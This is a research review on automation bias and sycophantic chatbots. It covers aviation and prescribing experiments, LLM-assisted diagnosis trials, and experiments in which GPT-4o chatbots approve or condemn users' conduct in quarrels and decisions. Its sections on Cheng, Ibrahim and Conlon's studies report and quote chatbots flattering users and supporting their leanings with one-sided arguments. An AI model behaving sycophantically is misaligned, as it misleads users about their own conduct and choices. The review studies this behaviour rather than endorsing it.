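*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce 6 events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never failed.

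Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain the omissions. On average, students guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Someone who expects an aid to miss about one event in five has reason to keep watching the gauges. But students who missed more events agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task. Some of them may have stopped looking without considering what the aid's silence meant. An omission error is therefore weaker evidence of what a person inferred than of what they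 did.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither error fell significantly when students had a second crew member, were ordered to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about the two errors cut commissions from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. The difference makes some sense, because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check.

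Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this literature in 2010. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They explained both problems largely in terms of attention. Skitka's result on commissions suggests that they were slightly too pessimistic about training, though their conclusion holds for omissions.

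In the experiment closest to the chatbot case, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Some scenarios had no alert system, some had one that worked, and some had one that missed the dangerous drug. Students could always open a drug reference with one click, and it would have revealed the danger.

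| Alert system | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Working, flagged the drug | 8% |
| Faulty, did not flag the drug | 78% |

The first row includes a baseline with no aid, which the robot experiments and the research on confronting prejudice lacked. Compared with that baseline, the miss rate was 41 percentage points lower when the aid gave a warning and 29 points higher when it failed to warn.

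The missing warning may not be the only cause of the students' errors. Whenever the system missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one, so students could see that it was checking for something. An aid that never flags anything might reassure people less. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no difference, which is a little surprising given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about competing tasks. But the students did only one task at a time, and occasional interruptions may not be enough to produce the effect.

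### How much is the absence of an objection worth?

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. A rational user would base compliance on how often the alarms are right, and reliance on how often the silences are right. These two rates can differ, as an invented example shows.

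Suppose people bring 1,000 plans to an aid, and 200 of the plans are bad. A strict aid objects to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. A lenient aid objects to 10% of the bad plans and 2% of the good ones.

| | Strict aid | Lenient aid |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans it lets through | 40 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Good plans it lets through | 720 of 800 | 784 of 800 |
| Chance that an unchallenged plan is bad | 40 in 760, or 5% | 180 in 964, or 19% |
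| Chance that a challenged plan is bad | 160 in 240, or 67% | 20 in 36, or 56% |

Before consulting either aid, the user should put the risk at 20%. Silence from the strict aid lowers it to 5%, while silence from the lenient aid lowers it only to 19%. A user who mistakes the lenient aid for the strict one will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 3.5 when the aid is silent.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a plan is bad start at 1 to 4. Silence multiplies them by the chance that the aid lets a bad plan through, divided by the chance that it lets a good one through. That ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for the strict aid, and 0.9/0.98, or 0.92, for the lenient one, which is close to the ratio of 1 at which silence would not change the odds.

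A user could fail to notice the difference because, as the last row of the table shows, both aids are right more often than not when they object. Someone who judges the lenient aid by its objections will therefore find it fairly sensible. Its failures are the bad plans it let through, and the user may never learn of those. The employee, for example, learns of one only if an auditor finds it.

People also seem to calibrate imperfectly when they do see the failures. In experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, although a rational user who noticed many false alarms would only comply less with alarms. Misses reduced only reliance on silence. Users may therefore find an assistant's silence less reassuring if it often objects to harmless plans.

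Silence and agreement are also weaker evidence that the user is right if the aid adjusts to what the user has already proposed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4 to help with diagnosis. Some doctors saw its diagnoses before giving their own, and others entered theirs first. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the system went first and 48% when it went second, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently.

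Doctors scored higher with the system than without it in both orders (85% and 82%, against 75%), so it helped despite this anchoring. But when a doctor enters three diagnoses and gets the same three back, the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Chatbot users who state their plans are in the same position as the doctors who gave their diagnoses first.

### Doctors given faulty advice by language models

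Most of the recent experiments on professionals using language models test commission errors. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

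Doctors who received error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If all of the loss came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because good recommendations helped the control group.

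A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light showing three other language models' ratings of each recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which cue helped, or whether a general warning to be careful would have done as well.

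Doctors sometimes reject a language model's wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 65% of cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The study did not randomize source quality, so the questions where a source seemed to support the model may have been harder.

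The published counts also imply that in the 44 decisions where the doctor's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong, the doctor never ended up with the right answer. When the model was right, doctors corrected 110 of 171 initial mistakes. In some of the 44 decisions the model agreed with the doctor, and in others it gave a different wrong answer. No comparison group took a second look without the model, so the model may not have prevented any corrections.

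Other studies of medical AI, not all of it based on language models, report very different rates of harm:

- According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When these were wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%.
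- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.
- In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

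Much of this spread comes from differences in how often the aid was wrong. The lung model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, whereas 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong. The overall rate of harm can therefore be low even if people often defer to the aid in the few cases where it is wrong.

Results from working clinics are milder. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference in notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans, between doctors who had a chatbot's help and doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because nobody planted errors.

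People may not be able to tell when an aid has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently noticed its influence but not whether it had made them more or less accurate.

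### "No error found" and "nobody would mind"

These experiments mostly concern questions with a correct answer, such as whether a gauge is in the red or a drug is dangerous. "No error found" is the same kind of factual judgement, whereas "nobody would mind" is a judgement about injunctive norms, and the employee could accept either one without the other. The employee might conclude from two neatly worded taxi entries that the form is in order, but still not know what the finance department would think of it.

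An aid's silence can reflect both. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reviews clinicians' notes and decisions at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones and a red pop-up for serious ones. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so the developers made the threshold more lenient. After that, the absence of a red alert partly reflected what the clinics were willing to accept.

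The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians improving their practice. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports that decisions and documentation improved but treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages don't measure what clinicians did when a green tick was wrong.

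Automation research applies well to norms that the user doesn't know but could look up. An employee who would otherwise have checked whether the company reimburses tips may not read the policy if the chatbot mentions no problem. What colleagues would think of the claim is also a fact, though it is harder to check. If the employee expects the chatbot to point out likely disapproval, its silence should make disapproval seem less likely to the employee, just as silence about a plan should make it seem less likely that the plan is bad.

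These findings apply poorly to the invented rides. The students in the simulator and the medical students missed things they hadn't checked, a gauge in one case and a danger in the other. The employee already knows that the rides never happened, so silence could matter only by making the lie seem less serious, and none of these experiments measured anything like that.

The aids in these experiments were also explicitly meant to catch problems, whereas a general chatbot asked for help with wording is not. Users may expect less of the chatbot and infer less when it raises no objection. But Lyell and colleagues never told their students which types of error the alert system looked for, and the students still missed more errors when it raised no alert. People may not think much about what an aid checks, and if so, some could take help with wording a claim as approval of the claim itself. To test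 this, researchers would have to show users the same uncritical reply and ask them separately how likely the claim is to contain a mistake and how many of their colleagues would object to it.

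## Does an AI's agreement change how people judge a quarrel and what they mean to do about it?

Many of the situations people bring to chatbots involve someone they know, who may be hurt and may deserve an apology. Cheng and colleagues based their experiments with human participants on such quarrels. The AI replies openly sided with some participants and against others, so nobody had to infer approval from silence or from a question. The experiments therefore test whether approval changes how people judge their own conduct and what they intend to do, which are the later steps of the endorsement hypothesis.

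### Four quarrels on paper

In study 2a, 804 Americans each read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and imagined having written it. In one, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the writer tells the family during Christmas at a brother's house. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas. In another, the writer gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer bag, and the girl's mother is furious at being outspent. Reddit users had judged all four writers in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers.

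Half the participants then read an approving AI reply based on GPT-4o's original answer. The other half read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to reach the opposite verdict, using a human commenter's arguments. In the pregnancy case, the approving reply called the writer thoughtful. The disapproving one called the writer's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might explain why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

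After reading the reply, participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They then rated how right or wrong their own behaviour had been and answered questions about repair intention, their stated willingness to apologise or make amends. The repair intention score was their average agreement with three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make the situation better, and that they should change something about themselves so that it would not happen again.

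On a seven-point scale, participants who read an approving response rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, and their intention to repair the relationship was 1.34 points lower. The published percentages imply that ratings of being in the right averaged about 5.3 after approval and 3.3 after disapproval, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 4.

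These effects are 1.3 and 0.8 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, which is very large for a single paragraph of text. But participants had only one side's short account and a reply telling them who was right, with no memories of the quarrel or relationship to protect.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone mattered. Half of the replies of each kind were plain, and the other half sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their repair intention. Among disapproving replies, the difference in feeling right between the plain and friendly versions could plausibly be from −0.16 to 0.47 points. Tone may therefore have a small effect, but not one close to the effect of the verdict.

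Cheng's team cited this result in their reply to Shaoshuai Meng's letter in *Science*. In the passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, they agree that researchers need to separate the effects of emotional validation and perceived authority, and point out that they had already separated sycophancy from warmth. The experiment shows that a reply can influence people without a chatty tone, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the verdict from that of comfort, because even the plain approving reply told the writer not to feel guilty about wanting to celebrate.

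The paper's closest measure of behaviour is the messages participants wrote to the other person. In these, 75% of participants who had read the AI's disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read its approval.

However, the recipients were imaginary, and the analysis was exploratory, not one of the planned tests. The instructions in Cheng and colleagues' preprint also asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", which pushed them to either admit fault or deny it. A person writing to a real sister-in-law could do neither and just ask how she is. Participants also wrote the message before giving their ratings, so some of the gap in the ratings may come from having just argued one side in writing.

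### Eight rounds about a real quarrel

Study 3 replaced the imagined quarrels with real ones. The researchers looked for people who had been through something very similar to one of four situations: upsetting a partner over a friend or an ex, meddling in someone else's business, leaving someone out, or making someone uncomfortable by sharing good news. They turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits at this stage and had 800 participants in the end.

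Each participant described the conflict to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. One system prompt instructed it to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both prompts instructed the chatbot to use a polite and empathic tone and not to suggest an apology, or any other step, unless the user asked about it. A difference in repair intention is therefore unlikely to come simply from one chatbot recommending apologies.

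The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were when the AI approved than when it disapproved, and gives 95% confidence intervals for the two main outcomes. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Repair intention | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
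| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's view of the quarrel were much smaller when the quarrel was real, even though the conversation was longer, perhaps because people who were there already have an opinion that a chatbot can only partly shift. People discussing a time they had left someone out were also 0.67 points more willing to make amends than those discussing a time they had meddled, a difference at least as large as the one between the two chatbots.

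In the live chat, talking to the approving chatbot rather than the disapproving one made people feel more in the right by roughly 0.63 standard deviations and less willing to make amends by roughly 0.26. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right than about 74% of those who talked to the disapproving one, and was less willing to make amends than about 60% of them. People can apologise to keep a friend even if they think they did nothing wrong, so it isn't surprising that intentions differed less than beliefs.

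The effects did not depend much on who the participants were. In the imagined quarrels, approval had a stronger effect on people who already liked AI, but this pattern did not reliably reappear in the live chats. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a human had written the reply did not remove the effect.

### Did approval or disapproval cause the gap?

All of these gaps are between the AI's approval and its disapproval. The results cannot show how people would have answered without the AI, because there was no neutral chatbot, no group that skipped the AI and no ratings from before the AI gave its opinion.

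In the live chats, people's ratings of how right they had been averaged about 5.1 with the approving chatbot and 4.1 with the disapproving one. If they would have averaged 5.1 without any chatbot, which is plausible because people tend to take their own side, then approval changed nothing and disapproval lowered the rating by about a point. If they would have averaged 4.1, approval caused the whole difference.

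If disapproval caused the whole gap, an agreeable assistant leaves users as they were and misses a chance to change their minds. If approval caused it, users would be better off not asking. The abstract in *Science* states that sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to repair conflicts, which fits only the second possibility, but the data show only that willingness was lower after approval than after condemnation.

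A neutral arm would show whether open praise has an effect beyond that of a noncommittal reply. It would be an imperfect baseline, since Cheng and colleagues found that "neutral" replies often came across as approval.

One could defend the comparison by arguing that these users should have heard disapproval. That argument is fairly strong for the imagined quarrels, because strangers on Reddit had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In those cases, the experiment approximates the difference between asking GPT-4o and asking Reddit.

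For the live chats about real quarrels, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations in which reasonable people could side with either party, and no outsider judged who was at fault. A chatbot that condemns every user in such cases is as one-sided as one that defends every user. It is therefore impossible to tell which group's judgment was more distorted, although the paper describes sycophantic AI as "distorting judgment".

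The experiment's approving chatbot was realistic in that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversation histories, endorsed users about as often as it did. The disapproving chatbot did not behave like either model.

The two chatbots differed in more than their verdicts. According to Cheng and colleagues, the approving one mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving one did so much more often. Some participants may have become more willing to apologise because the chatbot reminded them that a friend had felt left out, rather than because it disapproved of them. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that gave the same reminder while approving of what the user did.

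In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link to "downstream human behavior". Random assignment does show that the chatbot's stance caused the differences, but "behavior" is too strong. The outcomes were ratings and stated intentions, apart from the messages to imaginary people, and the researchers did not follow participants to see who apologised. Other experiments have measured choices with money at stake.

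Later studies with the same kind of chat don't always include the missing baseline. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, all 2,800 participants talked to a sycophantic model, and only the label above the chat varied.

### Replacing disapproval with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) supplies the missing comparison and reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. Cheng and Lee, the first two names on the *Science* paper, are among its co-authors.

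The chatbots again ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views. Making a neutral one took more work, because language models tend to agree even without instructions. The researchers let the model write an ordinary reply, then removed any validating language in a second pass. The resulting chatbot offered several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing. It is therefore more neutral than the assistants most people use, and perhaps a little colder in tone.

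In study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They cared more about getting emotional support from people than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), and also esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of one's strengths (by 0.64). There was no detectable difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

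In Study 2, 391 people talked with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot about their own situation, then rated the kinds of support it gave. The sycophantic one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support, 0.73 higher on esteem support and 0.39 higher on giving certainty about what to do next. The two did not detectably differ on informational support. So users notice open approval and value it even when the alternative is neutral, but they don't seem to mistake it for better information.

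The 592 people in study 3 named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

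The second result could matter for the endorsement hypothesis, because a user who feels no need to ask a friend about a plan won't hear any objection the friend might have. An assistant's approval could then affect what users do without changing their opinions, by ending their search for advice. But the study measured only expectations about a conversation that had not yet taken place, and the evidence on effort is fairly weak (a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time).

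### Three weeks of agreement

Study 4 followed 1,364 people, from a sample chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The challenging chatbot pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

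| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral, in standard deviations | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the AI over close people as a source of advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

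The first four rows list the main outcomes, only one of which showed an effect. People still preferred to ask friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 59% of this effect to feeling understood by the chatbot, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. The researchers did not randomly vary how understood people felt, which makes the explanation less certain than the effect.

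The most worrying result in the paper is that social satisfaction was lower with the sycophantic chatbot (5.51) than with the neutral one (5.70), though the difference is small and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Participants didn't report spending less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people come to judge their friends against a chatbot that understands them effortlessly. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This explanation differs from the endorsement hypothesis because it doesn't require the chatbot to change what anyone considers acceptable.

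After each conversation in the three-week study, participants also reported how certain they felt about their own perspective. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. An experiment without the neutral chatbot would have seemed to show that sycophancy raised certainty, when most of the difference may have come from the challenge. These results are what we would expect if disapproval caused much of the gap in the *Science* experiments.

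The other result, by contrast, suggests that approval might encourage people to go ahead with doubtful plans. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people in either of the other chatbot groups, and its advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. But someone who had decided to end a friendship before the conversation would also report a strong intention to follow the advice of a chatbot that agreed, because it is easy to accept advice to do what you already wanted.

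### Which objections remain?

People in the *Science* experiments might have trusted and preferred the agreeable chatbot only because they disliked the alternative, which had just condemned them. In Study 5, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to cite feeling understood than those who chose either alternative, but no more likely to cite useful advice. Dislike of being condemned therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for agreement, at least after three turns of conversation.

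The paper also looks beyond single conversations, unlike the *Science* experiments, but does less to reduce the reliance on self-reports. Its closest measure of actual behavior was time spent with other people, and the sycophantic chatbot made no detectable difference to that. Both papers used GPT-4o and American participants recruited online, so neither shows how people elsewhere would react or what effect newer models would have.

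The objection about disapproval is only partly answered, because none of the five studies had people rate who was right in a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues came close in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, which tested whether social satisfaction had dropped because the sycophantic chatbot turned people against those they had quarrelled with. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and they were no less inclined to take the other person's perspective.

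If the two groups were equally large, a study of this size would detect an effect of 0.17 standard deviations about 80% of the time. It would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.63, the difference between the approving and disapproving chatbots in how right people felt. Blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of feeling right, since a person can think nobody was at fault. Still, the result suggests disapproval accounts for a good part of the original gap in feeling right. Repair intention is harder to judge because, if approval caused half of the gap in that measure, its effect would be only about 0.13 standard deviations. A study this size would miss such an effect roughly four times in ten, even if it measured repair intention directly.

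A neutral chatbot also acquiesces, so the lack of a difference could mean that open approval has little effect, or that a noncommittal reply reassures people almost as much. Only a comparison with people who discussed the quarrel with nobody could show which explanation is right. Study 4 had a group without a chatbot, but its main outcomes concerned advice, relationships and self-image, not who was right in a quarrel.

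## Does an AI's agreement change what people actually do?

The experiments on quarrels mostly recorded how people felt and what they intended to do. To show that agreement changes what people actually do, an experiment needs a choice with real consequences and a comparison group that states the same leaning but gets no reaction to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's March 2026 experiment with 1,510 American adults had both, which makes it the best evidence so far on what happens when a chatbot goes along with people.

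Other experiments on conduct tested something other than agreement. In some, an AI or a robot urged people to do something they had not proposed. In others, a machine carried out people's instructions without commenting on them. Urging could change what people do even if agreement does not, so we can't infer the effects of acquiescence from the effects of urging.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

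Each participant made ten decisions, picked at random from 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the problems from other economists' earlier study, which kept them from choosing ones likely to produce a particular result. Twenty-four of the 30 involved real money, usually a few dollars. In one, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they invested in a fund, estimated a tax bill or decided how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. In the problem closest to the padded expense claim, participants knew a product's quality and could reveal it to a customer or hide it, and they earned more if the customer guessed a higher quality.

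After reading a problem, participants indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Each participant went through each version three or four times. Conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with a pre-written message stating the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message but left it unchanged 86% of the time.

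Most of the arguments each chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one.

Two published transcripts illustrate the difference between an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one. Both participants had $3, could put some of it into a fund shared with two strangers, and were leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but suggested contributing 40% to 50% as a middle ground, and the participant put in $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other participant, who had found people ungenerous before, "Your past experience is a valuable guide here," and that participant put in nothing. Two conversations prove little, but they show that the ordinary chatbot could sympathise with a participant's reluctance and still give reasons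 against it.

### Further apart or closer together?

If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call the distance between the two groups' average choices divergence. They estimate how a chat changes it with this equation:

Choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × T × LeanUp + β₂ × T × LeanDown + ε

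LeanUp is 1 for people leaning towards the higher option (such as sending more money) and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for people who did not. The terms then have these meanings:

- α is the average choice of down-leaners who had no chat.
- β₀ is the gap between up-leaners and down-leaners without a chat.
- β₁ is how far the chat moves up-leaners.
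- β₂ is how far the chat moves down-leaners.
- ε covers everything else that makes individuals differ.

The chat therefore changes the gap by β₁ − β₂. A positive result means divergence and a negative one means convergence. The estimates below are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on up-leaners (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
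| Effect on down-leaners (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Gap after the chat (1.028 without one) | 0.812 | 0.995 |

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned up and raised the choices of people who leaned down, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. Two groups that would have ended up a dollar apart on their own would end up about 79 cents apart after talking to it. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened, but with 30 problems, one result like that could easily be chance.

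The gap was about the same with the more sycophantic chatbot as with no chat at all. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.10 to +0.04, so the chatbot could have widened the gap by a few per cent at most. The added validation did make a clear difference compared with the ordinary chatbot.

Approval may still have influenced choices even though the sycophantic chatbot's net effect was close to zero. A chat contains both validation and information, and the two may have had opposite effects that cancelled out. The net effect is relevant to deciding whether to consult the sycophantic chatbot, but the difference between the two chatbots, which is 0.18 standard deviations, is the figure to use for judging whether validation influences choices.

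Even that difference may not come from approval itself, because the more sycophantic chatbot also gave more one-sided arguments. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, choices diverged more when a larger share of its arguments supported the user. Based on that relationship, raising the share from 62% to 77% should add about 0.19 standard deviations of divergence, almost exactly what the experiment found. The one-sided arguments could therefore explain the whole difference, but the relationship is only a correlation, and people who argue hard for their own side probably get more support.

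### How solid is the convergence?

Part of the convergence is an artefact of three problems that offered only two options. Someone who leans towards one of two options will usually choose it, so a change of mind can only bring the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these problems with people's certainty that an option was right, the average convergence fell from 0.207 to 0.134, which is still well above zero (both figures adjust for differences between people and problems).

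On the seven problems with a correct solution, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. Chats that only added noise to people's answers could also narrow the gap, but they would not make the answers more accurate.

The underlying model mattered too. Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o, the model used in the experiments on quarrels, and half on the newer GPT-5.2. Under the ordinary instructions, both brought choices closer together. Under the sycophantic ones, GPT-4o still did so slightly (−0.094), while GPT-5.2 had no detectable effect (+0.030). People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often (0.260 compared with 0.096). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to discount flattery, but they may differ from other people in many other ways.

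The result surprised researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann described the problems to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. About 82% expected choices to diverge, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have led some experts to overestimate its effect. Still, given these predictions, it is hard to argue in hindsight that nobody would have expected sycophancy to matter in problems like these.

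### Moral choices

The evidence is weaker for the eight problems that involved morality or other people's interests. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.070 in these problems and by 0.159 in the others, but both the 0.070 reduction and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in the moral problems by 0.077. This could also be due to chance, but an increase of about 0.2 is consistent with the data. The experiment therefore rules out a harmful effect on average, but not for plans like the employee's.

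The two groups' separate results are more reassuring. In most of the moral problems, "up" was the more generous, honest or cooperative option. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people who already leaned up a further 0.137 standard deviations in that direction. It did not push people who leaned down further down, and their estimate was +0.060, slightly towards generosity. Validation may have made generous people more generous without making selfish people more selfish. This is one comparison among many in an appendix, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

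### Surer of themselves

After deciding, participants rated how certain they were that the right choice lay on one side of a threshold rather than the other. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot widened by 0.12 standard deviations the gap in these ratings between people who leaned up and people who leaned down, while the ordinary chatbot did not widen it. The extra validation made people more confident in their leaning but didn't make their choices more extreme. In the live chats about quarrels, the two groups also differed more in how much they felt in the right than in how willing they were to make amends.

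A person who is surer of a choice may defend it longer or repeat it next time, but the experiment included no follow-up to test this.

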